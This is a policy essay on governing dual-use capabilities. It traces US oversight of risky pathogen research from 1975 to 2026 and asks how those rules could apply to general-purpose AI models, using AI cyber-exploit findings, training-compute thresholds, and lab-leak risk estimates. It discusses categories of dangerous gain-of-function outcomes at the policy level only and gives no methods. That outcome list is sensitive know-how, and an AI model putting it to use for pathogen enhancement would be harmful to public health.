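# Governing General-Purpose Capabilities That Serve Both Benefit and Misuse: Lessons from Dual-Use Biology for AI

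## What is being governed, and how to judge a rule

Knowledge, materials and tools are dual-use when they can serve both benefit and harm. A study of how a virus evades immunity can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and a program that finds security flaws can help whoever runs it fix or exploit them. The United States has tried to manage this problem in the life sciences since the 1970s, mostly by reviewing experiments before funding them. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks, including ones their developers did not plan for, now raise the problem in a new form. By 2023 the White House wanted evaluations of whether AI made chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats easier to develop (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

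Biology has a longer record of rules than AI does, and people now writing rules for AI would like to borrow from it. How much they can borrow depends on how closely an AI model resembles a biological experiment, and on whether the biological rules worked. It is hard to tell whether they worked, because when a rule stops work in one laboratory, the work may just move to another.

### Dual use

In 2001, researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had ended up with a strain of mousepox that overcame both vaccines and existing immunity. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. The result gives people working to protect against smallpox a reason to prepare other defenses in case a vaccine fails, but it also shows anyone who wants to start an outbreak that a vaccine may fail. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability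 Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, cites the experiment as a source of fear that terrorists could apply the techniques to the human virus.

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example from AI. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks on them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working attack on one component of the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic had not trained the model for this. The ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

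Repairing software flaws is hard to separate from attacking them, because an engineer cannot repair a flaw that nobody has found, and often the quickest way to prove that a flaw matters is to exploit it. The two tasks share most of their steps and diverge only late, when a person decides what to do with the finding. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where weapons work and ordinary research use much the same materials and technology, so an observer has trouble telling them apart. The difference lies in the intention of the person doing the work, which is hard to infer from a virus sample or a line of code.

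Anthropic gave its own biological example when it launched two more models in June 2026. It had tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. They did better than specialized protein models, again without training for the task. The company judged that the same skill could also help someone design dangerous viruses. It could not clearly separate the two uses, so it applied a broad restriction. Claude Fable 5, the version for general sale, passed most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to an older and less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same split in September for the 5.1 versions.

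Sometimes the harmful part of a project can be separated from the rest. Between 2018 and 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put four proposals through its special review for the riskiest pathogen research, and one combined such research with ordinary work. HHS funded only the ordinary part, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Since 2013, reviewers of this kind of research have also considered whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. Scientists disagree about how often one could. According to one report in GAO's literature survey, some of the knowledge can be gained only by enhancing a pathogen. One expert GAO interviewed thought the resulting information had no practical benefit.

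### US oversight from 1975 to 2026

Nearly all of biology is dual use to some degree, and no government has tried to oversee all of it. US policy singled out dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research reasonably anticipated to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Most of the argument has been about a smaller category that partly overlaps with DURC. It comes from gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. This is usually harmless, but a small part of the research could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, and that part is the smaller category.

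| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1975 | Biologists meet at Asilomar, California, and agree on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms |
| 1976 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues safety guidelines for such experiments |
| June 2007 | A federal advisory board defines DURC and proposes a way to review it |
| January 2012 | Influenza researchers voluntarily pause certain work on H5N1 bird flu |
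| March 2012 | The government tells funding agencies to review DURC that involves any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
| February 2013 | HHS adds a review above the funding agency for some H5N1 proposals |
| September 2014 | A new policy makes research institutions identify and oversee their own DURC |
| October 2014 | The White House pauses funding for selected gain-of-function research |
| 2017 | Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) begins, and HHS ends its part of the pause |
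| December 2022 | Congress orders a government-wide review policy for federally funded research on enhanced pathogens |
| May 2024 | The White House merges the DURC and P3CO policies, with effect from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | An executive order calls for a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research; NIH suspends projects in June |
| July 2026 | A new policy bars federal funding for that research and replaces the earlier review policies |

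Epstein traces the steps from 2012 to 2024, and GAO traces those of 2025. The last line refers to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. HHS announced the policy publicly on July 28 in *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026).

The concern behind these measures shifted over the half century. The scientists at Asilomar worried about accidents and left deliberate misuse off their agenda. By 2007 the advisory board was defining its subject by how other people might misuse research results.

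The policies' legal reach shifted much less. These research-review policies bind only federally funded work. Epstein explains that the executive branch can attach conditions to its own money but, without a statute, has no power over research that private bodies fund and carry out themselves. Congress could have granted that power in 2022 but chose to limit the law to federal funding. Most later proposals have the same limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* includes independent review and a ban among its options, both for federally funded research. According to a footnote on the first page of the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research would require further legislation.

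Federal money carries some duties beyond the work it pays for. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that receives federal life-science funds must check all its life-science research against the new definitions, regardless of who funds it. Once a year, it must also report any actual or potential DGOF research that is privately funded to its main federal funder, although the funding ban does not apply to that research. The policy strongly encourages institutions that take no federal funds to do the same, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. Separate regulations control who may possess certain listed pathogens, regardless of funding, but they do not require review of the purpose of most experiments.

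### An experiment and a general-purpose model

Biological oversight developed around the experiment, which is convenient to oversee because it is a discrete project. A named scientist, the principal investigator, proposes it, an institution houses it, and a funder can refuse to pay before work begins. The proposal describes what the team will work on and what it hopes to learn. The 2026 policy relies on all of these features. The investigator must state in writing, before applying, whether the research meets the DGOF definition, and must halt it and notify the funder within 24 hours if it later appears to. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the DURC list, which is few enough for a modest staff to read.

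A general-purpose AI model offers few of these handles. Its developer sets out to make a more capable model, then learns by testing what it can do. Only a month before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A committee reading the training plan for Mythos Preview would probably have found nothing about attacks on browsers. Biologists also get surprises, which is why the 24-hour rule exists. But a surprising result in virology still concerns the virus under study, whereas a general model may surprise its developer in any field its training data covers.

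After release, a model is one product with many uses and millions of users. Strangers decide what to use it for after it has been approved. A student, a hospital's security team and a thief may type the same question within the same hour. Private companies and their investors pay for the leading models, so conditions on federal research grants, the main policy tool in biology, would barely affect them.

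Who holds a model's weights makes the largest difference. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. As long as they stay on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten safeguards, look for abuse, or switch the model off. Anthropic once suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it. Nobody can do any of this with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because copies are on machines the developer doesn't know about.

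The contrast between an experiment and a general-purpose AI model can be overstated. An experiment ends in a paper, which can be copied as easily as a model's weights. Some AI tools also fall between the two, such as those built to predict or design proteins and genes. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of 57 leading tools that it examined closely, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component, and 61.5 percent of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A fully open-source tool of this kind has a narrow purpose, as an experiment does, but anyone can use it. The 2026 policy mostly leaves purely computational research alone, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern.

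A model that gives dangerous biological advice is in one respect less alarming than a laboratory that has made a dangerous virus, because a person still needs skill, equipment and materials to act on the advice. Chan and colleagues find that AI has so far helped people more with digital tasks than with physical ones. Computer attacks don't require that physical work, since the advice and the weapon are both software.

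### Counting what a rule stops and what it moves

If a rule ends most of some risky kind of work in the places it covers, part of that work stops permanently. Part may reappear under another funder, country, developer or label, which is called displacement. Epstein notes that work can escape US pathogen policy by using private money or moving to foreign laboratories. A team may also be able to relabel a project by describing it so that it falls outside the policy's definition, or by doing more of it on a computer.

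A short sum keeps track of the result. Set the risk from all the work before the rule at 1. The rule stops a share *s* of the work. A share *d* of the stopped work reappears, and the moved work is *k* times as risky as it was. The risk that remains is

(1 − *s*) + *sdk*

and the fall in risk is therefore

*s* − *sdk* = *s*(1 − *dk*).

With *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, the rule stops 80 of 100 equally risky projects and leaves 20 where they were. Of the 80 stopped, 40 restart elsewhere. If each original project counts as one unit of risk, the outcome depends on *k* as follows.

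| *k* | Risk of the 20 that stayed | Risk of the 40 that moved | Total (100 before the rule) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 20% fall |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 100 | none |
| 3 | 20 | 120 | 140 | 40% rise |

The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual rule. With no displacement at all, this one would have cut risk by 80 percent.

The rule helps if the product *dk* is below 1 and does harm if it is above 1, while *s* affects only the size of the effect. If *dk* is above 1 and stays there, widening a disappointing rule, which is the natural response, makes things worse. But a rule can still help despite a good deal of displacement. If only a tenth of the stopped work reappears elsewhere, that work would have to be ten times as risky as before to cancel the gain.

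*k* compares the risk in the place the work moves to with the risk in the place it left, which was not perfectly safe. In 2014, Epstein recounts, the government's leading laboratories reported a shipment of live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, and the discovery of smallpox vials that should have been gone 35 years earlier. *k* is above 1 if a project leaves such a laboratory for one with poorer containment and no inspectors, and below 1 if it moves to a better-run one. For AI, *k* may often be below 1, because a would-be attacker who cannot use the strongest model may have to settle for a weaker one. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, has filters that pass suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Even if every blocked attacker carried on with the weaker model, so that *d* = 1, a *k* of 0.5 and an *s* of 0.8 would still give a 40 percent fall.

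Real values are harder to get. *s* should measure risk rather than the number of projects, because if careful laboratories obey a rule and careless ones evade it, the rule may stop 80 percent of the projects but much less than 80 percent of the danger. The value of *d* depends on how the government writes the rule. The 2026 policy tries to keep research from moving to countries of concern by refusing federal money for work there, but it doesn't affect research those countries fund themselves. Its annual reports on privately funded work could give a first partial figure for *d*, covering work that changed funder but stayed at the same institution. They will not cover work abroad or in companies that take no federal money.

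Even the starting total is unknown. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk of research in high-containment laboratories, including privately funded research, but as of December 2025 the government had not acted on the recommendation. For now, the sum is more useful for testing an argument than for producing a figure. Anyone who credits a ban with a large fall in risk needs a reason to think that *d* or *k* is small. Saying that the ban backfired means putting *dk* above 1, a strong claim that needs evidence about where the work went.

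The sum leaves out lost benefit, which must be counted separately. Infectious disease experts quickly warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the 2026 policy's restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The size of that loss is disputed. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, four said gain-of-function research of concern had helped lead to vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Because the benefit and the risk are both so uncertain, subtracting one from the other would hide the disagreement in a single number.

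Displacement affects the benefit too. If work moves abroad and the results are still published, the world keeps the knowledge, but the country that imposed the rule loses trained people and some of its influence over safety. A rule can also destroy benefit where there was no risk. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters, which it had deliberately set to be cautious, were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about biology. The loss was much greater for a biologist, most of whose professional questions went to the older model.

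### Accident risk and information risk

Accident risk is the risk that material from the work escapes containment, and information risk is the risk that the work's results help someone do harm. Official documents usually draw a slightly different line, between biosafety and biosecurity. In the 2026 policy, biosafety means the practices and containment that reduce unintentional exposure or release, and biosecurity means protecting dangerous agents and critical information against theft, misuse and intentional release. Biosecurity therefore covers both a stolen vial and a misused paper. In the sum, the stolen vial belongs with the accidents, because the chance of a theft grows with the number of freezers that hold dangerous agents.

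The sum suits accidents because each project adds its own chance of one, whatever other laboratories are doing. If each project carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious escape (an invented figure), a hundred projects would together carry a chance of very nearly 1 in 100, and ending half of them would remove very nearly half of that risk. So it makes sense to ask what share of projects a rule stopped, what share moved, and how much more dangerous the ones that moved became.

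Risks from information don't add up in this way, because everyone who can read the first paper learns the finding, and a fifth paper with the same finding adds little. If ten research groups each have a 50 percent chance of independently publishing a particular dangerous result over the next few years, the chance that at least one does is 99.9 percent. A rule that stops eight of the ten still leaves a 75 percent chance. If half of those eight resume elsewhere, the chance rises back above 98 percent. At *k* = 1, the sum would have shown a 40 percent fall in risk under this rule, but the true fall is less than 2 percent. The factor *k* also loses most of its meaning, because a careless laboratory's paper is as informative as a careful one's.

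One release may thus be enough to enable misuse, at least by readers who already have the skill and materials, and no later rule can take it back. A restriction on information may then only delay misuse. That was part of the difficulty in 2011 and 2012, when the federal advisory board had to decide whether two H5N1 papers should appear in full. Delay can still be worthwhile, depending on how long it lasts and what defenders do in the meantime, but the sum includes neither factor.

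Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, with the stated aim of letting them start securing important software before similar models became widely available. At the time of the announcement, more than 99 percent of the flaws the company had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. They compare the model with fuzzers, programs that feed other software masses of random input to make it crash. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and to some extent they did, but they are now a standard part of defense. Carlini and colleagues are forecasting the effects of their own company's product, and they concede that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. Their forecast also depends on a speed of repair peculiar to software, where a patch can reach millions of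 machines within days of being written. A vaccine takes far longer to test, make and deliver, so delaying wider release by a few months helps less in biology unless work on a countermeasure is already under way.

A general-purpose model can pose either kind of risk, depending on how people access it. Misuse through a developer's own service resembles accident risk because it consists of many separate attempts, each with some chance of doing harm. Blocking most of those attempts reduces the harm roughly in proportion, minus whatever harm the blocked users do with other models. Releasing the weights is closer to publishing a paper. If four out of five developers withhold their weights and the fifth releases an equally capable model, anyone who wants the capability can download it.

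## Deciding which experiments or models a rule covers

Any oversight rule needs a trigger, the wording that decides whether a project or model must be reviewed. Dangerous work goes ahead unexamined if the trigger is too narrow, while an overly broad one makes reviewers spend their time on harmless projects and scientists wait months for permission they should not have needed. Since 2012, US biology policy has tried basing the trigger on the organism a project starts with, on the pathogen it is likely to produce, and on the damage that might follow.

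### Lists of pathogens and experiments

The 2012 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* combined two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus, highly pathogenic bird flu and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The other described seven effects an experiment might have, such as making an agent easier to spread or harder to treat. A project came up for review only if it matched an item on each list. Even then, the funding agency had to decide whether the work met the definition of dual use research of concern. When the U.S. Government gave research institutions their own duties in 2014, it kept the same two lists.

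Lists are easy to apply because biologists nearly always know which organism they are working with. MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, credited the DURC policy with clear criteria but warned that overlapping terms across biosafety policies led researchers and oversight groups to interpret them inconsistently. The lists would also have covered the H5N1 experiments that had just caused alarm, since, as Epstein notes, those experiments involved a listed virus and a listed effect.

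A list of organisms covers only those that somebody thought to include. No coronavirus was among the 15, although the 2003 SARS outbreak had already shown that one could cause a deadly epidemic. The extra review that HHS created in February 2013 was narrower, covering only certain H5N1 proposals. Within months, Chinese authorities were reporting deaths from H7N9, another bird flu, and in August HHS extended the review to that virus.

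Adding a name also has drawbacks, as GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains for the select agent list, a separate list of pathogens that laboratories may hold only under federal regulation. Officials told GAO that listing SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, would have burdened diagnostic and treatment facilities with reports and inspections during the pandemic. The law allowed HHS to waive those requirements for no more than 60 days. A new pathogen is therefore hardest to list when the most laboratories are handling it.

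One remedy is a longer list. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) extended the DURC rules to all select agents, every pathogen in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the group below. It also covered human pathogens with no assigned risk group if they require either of the two highest levels of laboratory containment, so the rules could cover a newly discovered virus without anyone adding it to the list.

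### The pathogen that comes out of the experiment

In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the federal board that had defined DURC, proposed looking at the pathogen an experiment would generate instead of the one it began with. The White House took up the idea in its P3CO guidance the following year. Under that guidance, a potential pandemic pathogen has to meet two conditions:

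- It is likely to be highly transmissible, and likely to be capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably among people.
- It is likely to be highly virulent, and likely to cause significant illness or death in people.

An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The starting organism does not have to be a pandemic threat, or even a human pathogen, as long as the result meets both conditions for a potential pandemic pathogen. A virus circulating in nature is never an ePPP, however dangerous it is, because nobody enhanced it.

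Epstein warns that the name can be misread to mean that the work must begin with a potential pandemic pathogen. GAO's summaries show how easily this happens. In both 2023 and 2026, they illustrated the category with pathogens that "already have" the potential to cause widespread disease. Research on such pathogens is covered, but a scientist who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that enhancing a milder virus was exempt.

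The guidance also had exemptions. The board had listed surveillance and vaccine production as work that would not usually need the extra review, but it insisted on review for any study that produced the kind of pathogen the review was meant for. The White House instead exempted this work outright. If surveillance, or making fast-growing virus strains for vaccines, changed a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, the result did not count as an ePPP. A project's purpose therefore decided whether anyone examined its risk, even though a virus made for a vaccine is no safer if it escapes. In its 2023 report, the board recommended removing the exemptions, and the 2024 policy removed them. That policy described such work as typically out of scope, but told researchers to watch for unexpected results that would bring it into scope.

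A rule that required high virulence might not have covered a pathogen much like the COVID-19 virus, which Epstein describes as highly transmissible but only modestly virulent. The 2024 policy lowered the requirement to moderate or severe disease, but still considered only human disease in this category. Epstein also found that its wording did not cover a pandemic pathogen made from a harmless microorganism or one designed from scratch. He expected neither to be feasible soon, but thought that AI design tools might eventually make the second possible.

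### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

The 2017 rules applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). Some researchers objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties before making it, and that if they could, the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent harm has to rely on reasonable forecasts, because the decision to allow an experiment must be made before its results are known.

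That answers the objection in principle but leaves open how likely the outcome has to be. GAO (2023) found that HHS had set no standard. One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean an ePPP was more likely than not, while others could take it to mean one was certain. If reviewers put the chance at 10 percent (an invented figure), the project would skip the extra review on either reading, which is hard to defend when the possible result is a pandemic.

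Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted that the phrase was open to interpretation, but NIH officials called the criteria well defined. Yet the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute most involved in this research, had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO recommended that HHS develop a standard, but reported that HHS had not done so as of December 2025.

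Under the U.S. Government's 2024 policy, an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood." They need not be confident that it will happen, but outcomes they consider technically possible and highly unlikely do not count. This definition excludes both readings GAO had heard, and the 10 percent project would probably now go to review. "Non-trivial" still has no number, so two careful committees could disagree about a 1 percent chance.

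### The dispute over the Wuhan grant

The best-known dispute about scope concerned NIH-funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. People used "gain of function" both in its broad scientific sense and for a much smaller set of pathogen experiments. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy focuses on the smaller set.

The Wuhan researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested whether the resulting viruses could infect mice altered to carry a human receptor. NIH decided that their grant fell outside the 2014 funding pause and, when it came up for renewal, outside the 2017 review policy. But it required the researchers to stop and report back if any of the hybrid viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus. This smaller trigger was easier to check than the main one because it depended on a measurement rather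 than a forecast.

At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, then director of NIH's allergy and infectious diseases institute, insisted that it had not. By Epstein's account, each was right under his own definition. Paul meant research that increased a virus's pathogenic properties, which the Wuhan work did. Fauci meant research that required P3CO review, and NIH had determined that the Wuhan work did not need it. Epstein concludes that NIH was entitled to make that decision because the policy's wording called for so much judgment, but allows that others may disagree with it.

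None of this settles where COVID-19 came from. Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or a natural origin, and NIH says the viruses in this project were too genetically different to have produced SARS-CoV-2. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the allegation of a laboratory leak drew new attention when Fauci testified at another contentious Senate hearing in July 2026, the day after the new policy came out.

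GAO used another definition in its 2026 review. It counted any research that adds, enhances or removes a trait in a microorganism, if the change could increase the risk of illness or death in people. This definition covered a 2016 study of a vaccine meant to spread by itself among African wildlife and protect the animals from Ebola, though GAO noted that the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to pass from animals to humans. Anyone who quotes a figure for the amount of "gain-of-function research of concern" should therefore say whose definition it is based on.

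### A survey that does not match the record

Only four proposals went through the special HHS review between 2018 and 2024. Epstein compares that number with a spring 2024 survey in which Gillum and colleagues asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions conducted research that "may generate" ePPPs. Of 361 responses, 63 (about 17 percent) were "yes." Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein estimates that the answers still represent many tens of institutions.

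Epstein offers two explanations and finds neither reassuring. The respondents may not have known the official definition and assumed that the category was much broader than it is, which would mean that the people responsible for applying the rule did not understand it. Or the respondents may have been right, which would mean that most ePPP research was never sent for the extra review.

The survey results cannot show which explanation is right, because the survey did not collect project descriptions. Another 44 of the 361 respondents said they did not know whether their institution did such work, which suggests that confusion explains at least part of the gap. Some of the gap could also exist without anyone making a mistake, because the HHS review covered only proposals for HHS money and exempted vaccine and surveillance work, while the survey question had neither limit. To find out how much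 work the trigger missed, someone would have to sample projects from the institutions that answered "yes" and check each against the definition.

### Judging by consequences

The U.S. government's 2026 policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research in two steps. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. The agent becomes more harmful. This includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognize.
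2. It disrupts a beneficial immune response or makes a vaccine against it less effective.
3. It resists useful preventive measures or treatments, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate.
5. It can infect different hosts or tissues.
6. A human, animal or plant population becomes more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

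The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences."

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on what the research might lead to. That is true of the DURC rules, though P3CO had already stopped relying on named pathogens in 2017. The new policy keeps the seven effects listed in 2012, almost word for word, as its seven outcomes, but drops the list of 15 agents. It now applies to almost any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food, water or materials.

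Without the names, the policy's scope is limited mostly by the test of consequences. Researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test drugs in the animals, and this changes which hosts the virus can infect, which is outcome 5. Whether such a project is covered depends on how much damage it could do to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy gives examples, including a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity, but sets no minimum probability for them. Under a footnote, any contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm, so a project's benefits can affect whether it counts as dangerous.

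The policy bars federal agencies from funding DGOF research but lets them fund *potential* DGOF research once an independent federal body has confirmed that it is not the barred kind. Research falls into the potential category if it "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes and meets the same test of consequences. The policy applies the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated," including the non-trivial likelihood, to outcomes that a project "has the potential" to produce, but it does not define "substantial risk." Reviewers must therefore distinguish a substantial risk from a non-trivial one without a figure for either, and their judgment decides whether a project is reviewed or banned. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised institutions guidance within 120 days. Until NIH issues its own requirements, projects that it had already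 flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold.

The table applies three of the triggers to four simplified projects. The answers are readings of the policies' wording, not official rulings.

| Project | 2012 lists | 2017 ePPP rule | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals | Covered | Covered if the result would probably spread widely among people | Covered, and probably barred |
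| Combining parts of bat coronaviruses | Not covered, since no coronavirus is listed | Depends on the forecast | Depends on the forecast and the possible damage |
| Making a fast-growing strain for a vaccine | Covered only with a listed agent and a listed effect | Exempt | No automatic exemption; benefits count in the weighing |
| Making a crop disease more destructive | Not covered, since no plant disease is listed | Not covered, since only human disease counts | Covered if the damage to farming could be significant |

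The 2026 definition has the fewest gaps of the three, but it leaves the most to judgment. A cautious university may flag far more work than the government intended, while one that wants the grant can argue that its project's consequences would be minor.

### Why a project trigger does not sort AI models

Biology policy has addressed AI only lightly. In a voluntary section outside its binding scope, the 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee computational research, whoever funded it, if it could produce models that directly enabled the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent. It advised them to consider whether to do the research at all and how to share the results and data responsibly. The 2026 policy drops this advice, and its rules do not cover most purely computational research until someone proposes to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out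 of it. Nextgov reported that the White House plans to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

Extending the biological triggers to general-purpose models would not help much. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, has learned about all 15 agents in the 2012 test from textbooks and papers, and it can discuss all seven effects. The definition of DURC would not narrow the field either, since every frontier model can supply some knowledge that others could misapply. The list of agents picks out a few hundred of the biology projects NIH supports each year, but the same test would cover every leading AI model, so reviewers could not use it to tell which ones needed more attention.

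Applying the rule to a smaller unit does not solve the problem. A training plan may give no indication of what the model will be able to do, as happened with Mythos Preview. A single conversation may have an obvious purpose, but there are far too many conversations for any committee to review, so software has to sort them.

A rule could cover all frontier models. Only a few companies build them, so this is more practical than reviewing every biology laboratory. But if the rule covers only the leading models of the day, a model as capable as last year's best drops out of scope, even though it still contains the same information about pathogens. A fixed capability threshold keeps that model in scope but covers more developers every year, as the same ability becomes cheaper to produce.

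### Compute, revenue and capability

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a fixed threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning toward it.

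A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For most language models, a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over the line, though it would still need about eight times as much compute to reach California's.

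The main advantage of a compute threshold, as with a pathogen list, is that people can check it in advance without agreeing about danger. It also has a similar defect, because it measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do. Better training methods produce more ability from the same number of operations, and a small model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain some of that model's skill with little compute. The EU act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and letting a developer above it argue that its model poses none.

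Compute thresholds set for general-purpose models can miss specialized biological ones. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The rule of thumb puts its training at roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

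Revenue thresholds limit a rule's heavier duties to developers that can probably afford a compliance staff. SB 53 places these duties on frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however, because a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a highly capable model and release its weights while staying below the threshold. Counting affiliates does at least prevent a large company from avoiding the duties by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

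Capability thresholds are the criterion most directly tied to the risk, and so far they appear mainly in companies' own frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" level for biology at meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables a novice with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. The fixed date matters because if each model were compared only with the one before it, small improvements could add up to a large increase in ability without any of them crossing the threshold.

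Like the ePPP definition, these thresholds concern the result rather than the ingredients, and they raise the same forecasting problem. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. This standard is more cautious than "more likely than not," but the company chose it voluntarily. A developer that applies its own threshold is in much the same position as the funding agencies that decided which proposals to refer under P3CO, but it faces added pressure because a finding of danger may delay its product.

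A rule can also use compute and capability in sequence, much as the 2012 policy used its lists to find projects and then left the harder judgment to people. A compute threshold can determine which developers have to test their models, and the results, including those from trials measuring how much a model helps novices, can determine which safeguards apply. This approach still depends on someone testing models below the threshold, and Evo 2 shows why a low operation count is not enough to exclude a biological model.

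## Estimating the risk and the benefit

Once a rule covers a project or a model, someone has to judge whether the likely benefit justifies the risk. Biologists have mostly done this by multiplying probabilities taken from accident records. AI researchers have run experiments in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. Neither method has yet produced a figure that both supporters and critics of the work accept.

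### The chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic

Two months after the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014, two public health researchers published a short calculation of the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, began with how often laboratory workers infect themselves. US records showed four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Simple epidemic models put the chance that one such infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread worldwide at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives

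0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1%

as the chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year.

To estimate the death toll, they noted that past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and assumed that a new strain would kill between 1 and 60 percent of the people it infected. With 7 billion people, that comes to about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The article as first published gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which doesn't match its inputs.) Multiplying these figures by the yearly chance gives an expected toll of roughly 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many imagined years, and nobody dies in nearly all of them.

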